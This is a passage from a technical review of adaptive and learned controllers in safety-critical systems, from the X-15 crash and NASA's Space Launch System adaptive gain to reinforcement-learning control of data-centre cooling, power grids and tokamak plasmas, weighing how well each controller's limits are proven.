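The low gain would hardly have mattered in thick air. But the MH-96 also switched the steering rockets according to the gain, on the assumption that a high gain meant thin air. It turned them on when the average gain passed 90 per cent and off when it fell below 60 per cent. Because noise held the gain down, the rockets stayed off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, had no cockpit indication of this.

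According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Adams reported computer and instrument warning lights, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers acknowledged the lights but kept telling him the flight looked good. Near the top of the climb, he switched to a separate manual stick for the rockets. He apparently misread his attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the aircraft further off its heading. By about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. Ten seconds into the spin, a circuit meant to detect a failed gyroscope registered the rapid rotation as a fault and switched off the yaw damping.

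The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at about 120,000 feet. All the gains were then at their maximum, because the large commands and rotation rates had hidden the signals that would normally lower them. Seven seconds later the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing one cycle every 1.5 seconds. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds, or about 11 cycles, after the oscillation began.

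### How much of this was the adaptive controller's fault

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only fatal one to a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Researchers have reached different conclusions about the controller's role.

Thompson and Welsh blame the loss only partly on adaptation. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this failure, and an all-electric stick might have. But they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such compromises.

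Barshi and colleagues emphasize the systems around the controller more, citing untested experimental equipment and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert the pilot. They believe the aircraft could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted the mission at the first malfunctions. But they also conclude that the oscillation induced by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft, and that switching the MH-96 off when Adams moved to manual control would probably have prevented it. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions.

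In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, began to spin and developed an oscillation in the adaptive gain. Unlike in Adams's flight, the aircraft did not recover from the spin and the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive. They conclude that the fault changed the aircraft's dynamics more than the MH-96 could handle.

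Dydek and colleagues' simulation shows, as they say, one way such a crash could happen, but it is weaker evidence of what did happen. In the flight record that Thompson and Welsh describe, the noise acted mainly on the gains, and through them on the rockets, without disabling one side of the tail. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic control loop, so it couldn't include a misread display.

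The same doubt applies to their remedy, a modern adaptive controller with a Lyapunov proof. With it, the simulated aircraft recovered from the fault and finished the manoeuvre. One simulated fault can't support their further claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes a controller that allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move, but in the real accident the surfaces were at the limit of how fast they could move.

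The flight record points to two separate errors in how the gain changer set the gain. Above the atmosphere the gain was too low, which switched off the rockets and contributed to the spin. After the spin it was too high, which led to the breakup. An upper limit on the gain that fell as the air thickened would have addressed the second error, but to address the first, the switch that controlled the rockets needed a measure of altitude or air density other than the gain.

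### A gain that returns to one

NASA returned to adaptive control for the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries its Artemis missions towards the Moon. A large rocket tends to tip over without control, it bends, and fuel sloshes in its tanks. The controller's gain must be high enough to keep the rocket from tipping but low enough to avoid exciting the bending. *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, by Orr and VanZwieten, shows that for one typical vehicle 30 seconds after launch, the control loop is stable for gains from about 0.28 to 2.0 times the design value.

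Their method, adaptive augmenting control, keeps a conventional controller with scheduled gains and multiplies its command by a number kT. In an early version,

kT = k0 + ka

dka/dt = A(1 − ka/kmax)e² − B·w·ka − C(kT − 1)

Here e is the tracking error and w measures high-frequency activity in the command, which is a sign of bending, sloshing or an overworked actuator. The first term raises the gain when the rocket responds too weakly, and the second lowers it when the command starts to oscillate. The third is a leak that pulls kT back to 1, so the conventional controller operates without adjustment whenever nothing is wrong.

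With k0 = 0.5 and kmax = 1.5, kT stays between 0.5 and 2. Suppose C is 0.1 per second. If the error makes Ae² equal to 0.3, kT settles at 1.67. Doubling the error raises kT only to 1.89, because the first term shrinks as the gain nears its limit. If the tracking error is zero and Bw is 0.4, kT settles at 0.6.

| | MH-96 on the X-15-3 | Adaptive augmenting control |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Edge of oscillation | Conventional controller, kT = 1 |
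| What raises the gain | No oscillation detected | Tracking error |
| What lowers the gain | Oscillation detected | Oscillation detected, or the leak |
| Range of the gain | The same for the whole flight | 0.5 to 2 times a scheduled gain |
| If oscillation goes undetected | Gain climbs to its maximum | Gain rises only if tracking is poor, and at most doubles |

Orr and VanZwieten say that this design, with digital filters that don't saturate as the X-15's electronics did, eliminates the failure modes of the MH-96. That is fair for the saturated circuit, but the upper bound on the gain does not guarantee stability by itself. In their example, doubling the gain takes a normal rocket to the edge of instability. They allow designers to set the bound slightly above that edge, so that the controller has more room if the engines are weaker than expected. The design then relies on the second term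 to bring the gain back down.

*Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) reports a Lyapunov proof for the other two terms but not for that one, and the proof required changes to the algorithm. For the rest, the team combined several methods. They used the circle criterion, the test that gave the safe interval for the Rohrs plant, to check whether the bounds were reasonable even if kT varied in the worst possible way. In detailed simulations, adaptation added an average of 5 decibels of gain margin, a factor of about 1.8, and reduced phase margin by about 5 degrees.

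### Forcing the limits to act

The ordinary simulations varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings at random. They tested the adaptive part poorly because the conventional controller handled every combination so well that the adaptive gain, kT, needed little adjustment. Doubling most of the variations still made little difference, except when the two solid boosters burned out unevenly. The team therefore wrote 48 extreme cases by hand. In one, the engines' swivelling excited the rocket's bending until the actuators were more active than they could survive. With adaptation on, kT dropped and the actuators survived.

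NASA used an F/A-18 fighter for tests in the air. In late 2013, onboard computers masked the fighter's pitching behaviour and made it respond like the far heavier rocket, while a prototype of the rocket's software steered. Each run lasted about 70 seconds. A monitor disengaged the experiment if the simulated rocket bent by more than 5 feet at its tip or exceeded a load limit. NASA has also used F-18s to test other adaptive controllers. Less, a NASA test pilot, describes flights of research controllers meant to help after structural damage or the failure of a control surface.

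The aircraft flew more than 100 of these runs. The most convincing ones used real vibration of the fighter's airframe instead of simulated bending. Engineers identified the main vibration and amplified it through the controller until the loop was unstable, and the adaptive gain suppressed it in flight. This is direct evidence that the mechanism for lowering the gain works on a real structure with real sensors and actuators.

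The F/A-18 tests, however, used an earlier version of the algorithm. NASA revised it for the rocket's first launch, and *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes the revised version. It computes a target gain of 1, plus a term for tracking error and minus a term for high-frequency activity, then clips the target to the allowed range and smooths it with a filter. The filter keeps the gain from cycling when it is driven to its limits. The team checked later versions by analysis and in a ground laboratory. The F/A-18 tests also covered adaptation only in the pitch axis, whereas the rocket's controller adapts in three axes.

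### When a pilot adapts too

X-15 flights had shown that a pilot's commands can disturb an adaptive gain. Because astronauts may one day steer the Space Launch System by hand, Hanson, Miller and colleagues had two test pilots fly 25 of the F/A-18 runs manually, as described in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*. A pilot who sees a growing error tends to correct harder, and the adaptive controller raises its gain in response to the same error, so together they could overcorrect.

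The pilots rated each run for oscillations their own control might cause. Their ratings changed as they learned the task. With a normal rocket and adaptation switched off, one pilot first reported divergent oscillations, a rating of 5, and later in the flight gave the same configuration a 3. By then the pilot had stopped chasing the error and was setting a steady pitch rate. For most of the failure cases, each pilot flew only one run with adaptation and one without. A difference of one or two points between such runs could easily come from practice, so Hanson and colleagues compared only back-to-back runs and also recorded tracking error and stick activity.

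### The Artemis launches

The Space Launch System first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. Sloss (2023) reports in *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* that the ascent was normal and that the first reviews found no faults in the vehicle or its software. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the adaptive part of the controller worked as intended and responded as it should when a flight stays within expectations.

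Noise, wind and vibration during an actual launch did not cause harmful changes in the adaptive gain, which was the main risk of including it. This is meaningful evidence for a controller designed not to interfere in normal flight. But the rocket never needed the adaptive gain to save it, so the launch could not show whether it would have.

NASA's case for carrying the system rests partly on past launch failures. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket was lost because its designers had the frequency of a bending mode wrong. The controller excited the bending, and the nozzle actuators moved back and forth until they ran out of hydraulic fluid. The system is meant to handle this situation by lowering the gain when the command starts to oscillate. VanZwieten and colleagues list the Conestoga among three launchers that such a feature might have saved, but nobody has tested this by flying one of them with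 it.

The second launch carried four astronauts. It took place on 1 April 2026, and the core stage shut down and separated as planned after about eight and a half minutes (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration*, 2026). Two successful ascents are a very small sample. If each launch had the same chance of failure, two successes would rule out only a chance above 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence that the adaptive gain can recover a vehicle in trouble still comes from the F/A-18 and from simulation.

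## What use in power grids, cooling plants and fusion has shown

Learned controllers have run for much longer on the ground than NASA's adaptive gain has in flight. The longest runs have been in cooling plants, which respond slowly and keep their conventional controls beneath the learned ones. Fusion experiments are a harder test because a network may have to hold a plasma that would otherwise drift into the wall within milliseconds. However, each run lasts a few seconds at most.

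### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google started using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres. Operators applied the recommendations by hand and found that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which applies the settings itself while operators supervise.

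Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards combinations with uncertain predictions and those that break the operators' constraints, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks this choice against its own constraints before applying it. If the plant still violates a constraint, conventional rules take over gradually, to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also switch to these rules at any time.

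The design therefore combines output bounds, a filter and a fallback, but Gamble and Gao don't offer a proof for any of them. Operators chose the constraints, and Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the savings. The argument for stability is mainly that the networks act much more slowly than the local loops.

Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent, measured against the plants' own history. These figures also include the effects of anything else that changed, such as new equipment or better maintenance, and not just those of the networks. In 2016, Google had claimed a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes objections that this claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. Uptime Institute's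 *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

### Two buildings on alternate days

A later trial used a much better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a similar system at a university and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The system used reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, in this case for using less energy. The controller adjusted 12 settings, including the chilled-water temperature (between 40 and 52 °F) and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers running.

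For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

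These figures are convincing for those sites and months. They may not hold for a whole year, because the savings were largest in cool weather with light demand and smaller when the equipment ran near capacity. But engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, so the savings compared with an average plant could be larger.

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. The software could guarantee the constraints on settings because it only considered settings that satisfied them. For the constraints on measurements, it relied on ten neural networks to predict what each setting would do. It added the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and rejected any setting for which the total broke the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6. The setting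 passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.6. Even if prediction errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, a setting that only just passed would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time.

The safety filter had no safety proof. In practice, the learned controller satisfied the measurement constraints about as often as the rule-based one, and both violated some constraints that the engineers had set too tightly.

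To prevent frequent cycling, the trial also set a dwell time, under which a chiller could turn on and off at most once every two hours. But the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so their predictions couldn't show whether one fewer chiller would be enough for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for that decision. In general, a controller that can't reverse a choice for a fixed time needs predictions that cover at least that time.

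Past data caused the same identification problem as the tank that sat at a steady 60 °C. The rule-based controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore them and predict energy use from conditions such as weather and demand. The team gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from the learned controller, although it had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. The learned controller also made exploratory choices 5 per cent of the time, and these served as a test signal. Before deploying a new version, engineers checked whether its predictions changed correctly when they altered one setting, such as the number of chillers.

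One of the controller's improvements depended on a sensor fault. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor to which the 45 °F limit applied, so the controller learned that it could safely request 47 °F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would produce water 2 °F over the limit until the controller adjusted. Luo and colleagues recorded a sudden recalibration of this kind. The networks retrained daily, which still left enough time for a violation.

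### Learned cooling since the trials

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on recorded operating data and let it run air-cooling units in closed loop in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy without violating a safety or operating constraint. By the calculation used earlier for failure rates, 2,000 hours without a violation support 95 per cent confidence only that violations happen less than once every four weeks on average. That rate could be acceptable if a violation means a brief rise in air temperature, but not if it creates a hazard.

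Data-centre operators have since described their own systems. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use in various weather conditions. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, says that Equinix uses reinforcement learning to make small airflow changes, with guardrails that keep them within safe operating limits. Because these are the companies' own accounts, they are better evidence that such systems are in use than of how much they save.

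Researchers who review the field remain cautious. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Some newer systems have been tested only in simulation. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes hardware tests, then shadow running, then limited control of non-critical equipment, much like the stages proposed earlier for the overflow tank.

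### Power stations and grids

Electricity networks leave less time to correct errors than cooling plants do. Some learned controllers in the power industry control single machines. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a gas-turbine controller that Dubai's electricity and water utility and Siemens Energy developed in 2019 using a simulated copy of the turbine.

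Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm tested learned control of inverters to regulate grid voltage, first in simulation and then on hardware. KTH's *AI protects power grid from fluctuations caused by renewable power and EVs* (2024) describes a demonstration on a small power network in a laboratory. Each energy source had its own learned controller, which acted without real-time communication with the others. Cuthrell (2024), in *Deep Learning AI Targets Renewable Voltage Instability*, adds that the team simulated a modified 33-bus feeder and compared the method with centralised and decentralised alternatives. The new method had low power losses and no voltage violations.

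The team restricted the controllers to actions that kept the grid within its physical limits, and Cuthrell reports a guarantee of "100% safety". Like the stability proofs for voltage control, this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the grid model. The laboratory test supports it for one small network. Neither account covers how long the hardware ran or what would have taken over if a controller had failed, so the test is weak evidence about reliability.

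KTH's *AI for energy* says the group is working with converter suppliers and grid operators on practical applications. Other inverter controllers have only reached real-time simulation. In *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated attacks lowered the voltage set points of every inverter that was setting the grid's voltage. The inverters became unstable without the learned controllers and returned to the desired range with them.

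### Holding a plasma with a neural network

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes it unstable, so it drifts up or down faster and faster unless magnetic coils push it back.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network in simulation to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. The team ran the trained network on the real machine without adjusting it. In one experiment lasting about a second, the plasma's shape was off target by an average of 0.75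 centimetres, and the goal was to stay within 2 centimetres.

In another, the network held a plasma whose vertical instability grew at a rate of 1,400 per second, so any deviation would have doubled every half millisecond, too fast for an operator to intervene. Simple proportional feedback cannot stabilise a plant whose instability grows at rate a if the total delay exceeds 1/a, which is 0.7 milliseconds here. The network had 0.05 milliseconds for its calculation, and the team checked this timing before each deployment.

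The network's operating limits were much less formal than its timing requirement. During training, the simulation stopped and imposed a large penalty whenever the network broke a limit, such as the one on coil current, or reached conditions that the simulator modelled badly. The network learned to avoid these states, but this method does not prove that it will avoid them on the machine. Degrave and colleagues leave a mathematical analysis of robustness to future work.

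The team relied on varied training in a simulation that included sensor noise and delays, with different values for plasma pressure and resistance in each run. The power supplies could stick at zero output when a current changed direction, so the team penalized currents near zero during training, and the network learned to apply more voltage when crossing zero. This solved a problem the engineers already knew about, but they would not have discovered a fault missing from the simulator until the experiment.

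Experience with cooling suggests checking a learned controller's commands during operation. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a method that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected its own unsafe commands. This method had far fewer temperature violations than one that only penalised them in training.

### More machines, and the same steady errors

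Later experiments used networks to control other tokamaks, often for short periods with conventional control before and after. On China's HL-3, a network controlled the plasma's shape for 400 milliseconds alongside a PID controller, which responds to the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) reports a 30-millisecond transition at the start and end of this period. The handover still disturbed the plasma briefly before the network corrected the disturbance.

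In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. They ran the tests at the end of experiments so that a failure would not spoil other teams' work. The networks set 18 coils 4,000 times a second, with every command between −10 and 10. At first, a separate conventional loop, five times as fast, helped hold the plasma's vertical position. In one later experiment, they switched that loop off partway through, and control remained about as good.

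In the same experiment, the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall than intended. The plasma was hotter than in the reference case, and the network used 15 per cent less total coil current. Every command was within its bounds, but those bounds applied only to the coils. Keeping the plasma away from the wall would have required a limit on its position, such as a barrier condition. A second set of networks, trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure, kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target.

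*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a neural network with the PID controller on a machine in China. The network took over from the PID controller in more than ten experiments, setting the voltage of one coil between −180 and 180 volts. In seven of them, the team compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the network. Both usually kept the average position error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the network used less voltage every time. The network always went second, so changes in the plasma could explain some of the difference. The seven comparisons also cover only 0.7 seconds of learned control in total.

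Several of these controllers settled slightly off target, as the heated tank did under a cold leak. A network that responds only to current measurements can have this weakness, as proportional feedback does. Degrave and colleagues noticed the offset on TCV. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) list it among the drawbacks that have limited the method's use, and they reduced it by giving the network the accumulated error as an input. In simulations by Xing and colleagues, adding this input cut the network's time-weighted error from about twice the PID controller's to less than half of it. An accumulated error also needs anti-windup protection.

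In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues trained a controller without a physics simulator. They built 25 predictive models from records of about 18,000 DIII-D experiments, or roughly 20 hours of plasma, and trained the controller on all of them. In a real experiment, it adjusted heating, gas and particle beams to control how fast different parts of the plasma rotated. It responded to changes in the target, but a steady gap remained between the target and the actual rotation. Part of the difficulty was that the training data contained carefully processed measurements, while the live controller received noisier estimates.

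Learned plasma controllers can also help designers plan experiments in simulation, where they pose no risk to the machine. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) describes one such controller for the EAST tokamak.

### Which limits had a proof behind them

The table sorts the main cases by how close each controller came to routine service. "Supervised" means a trial on a working plant, and "autonomous" means continuing operation without a person approving each command.

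| Level | Case | Reported running time | Main limits | Basis for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Liquid-cooling benchmark | None on a real plant | Guardrails on temperature and power | Still in development |
| Simulation | EAST experiment planning | None on a real plant | Offline use only | No access to the machine |
| Laboratory hardware | Stockholm microgrid | Not stated | Permitted actions | Guarantee reported, then a hardware test |
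| Laboratory hardware | TCV | About 1 second per experiment | Penalties during training, fixed handover time | Tested |
| Laboratory hardware | DIII-D shape control | Up to 3 seconds | Command range, separate vertical loop at first | Judgement, then tests |
| Laboratory hardware | EXL-50U | Up to 0.2 seconds in the published example | Voltage range, timed takeover | Power-supply limit and judgement |
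| Supervised | Two buildings with Trane | 3 months each, on alternate days | 83 constraints, two-hour chiller rule, fallback | Settings guaranteed by construction, the rest by judgement and prediction |
| Supervised | Production data centre | 2,000 hours | Safety and operating constraints | Tested |
| Autonomous | Google's data centres | At least 9 months | Narrow range, two checks, fallback | Judgement |

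Controllers with more running time do not necessarily have stronger evidence for their limits. Google's cooling system ran for months on limits that people chose, while proofs are most common for controllers that have only run in simulation. Informal limits are workable in cooling plants because a poor setting usually wastes energy before it endangers anything, and a conventional controller is ready to take over. Inverter and plasma controllers work on a much shorter time scale, so experience with cooling is little guide to whether informal limits would be enough for them.

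The tokamak runs have a different kind of protection because each one ends within seconds. They show that a frozen network can stabilise a very fast plant, but a power station would need the same performance for months, as its equipment changed and with no convenient time to stop.

### Interventions and near misses

These accounts give few details about what went wrong, though Luo and colleagues give the most. In their trials, the rule-based controller took over when the learned one broke a constraint by too much or found no acceptable setting. Staff from either company could also switch the learned controller off. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other, as with the tank's overflow and pump filters, and no setting could satisfy them all. Missing or faulty sensor data caused other problems. After a manual shutdown, Trane's staff had to switch the learned controller back on.

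But Luo and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened, and Gamble and Gao don't say how often Google's system fell back to its conventional rules. Without those counts, readers can't work out how much of the safety came from the learned controller and how much from the fallback. The share of time spent under the fallback, one of the measures that Hobbs and colleagues recommend, would be easy to publish.

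The fusion papers report more of the difficulties. In one EXL-50U experiment, the network held the plasma steady for 100 milliseconds. The plasma current then began its planned decrease, which changed the plant, and the plasma's position drifted and oscillated more and more under the same frozen network. After another 100 milliseconds, the conventional controller took over as scheduled, and the plasma continued to move widely. Xing and colleagues exclude the period after the handover from their assessment because the network was no longer controlling the plasma.

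The timed handover matters for a safety assessment because the fallback has to start from whatever state the network has left the system in. A Simplex monitor would have handed over while the fallback could still recover.

In an earlier series of 251 EXL-50U experiments, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical control caused 77 per cent of those. The network kept control stable in more than ten takeovers, which looks promising against that record, but the takeovers covered only short, chosen parts of each experiment. They don't yet show that the network would lose the plasma less often than the controller it replaced.
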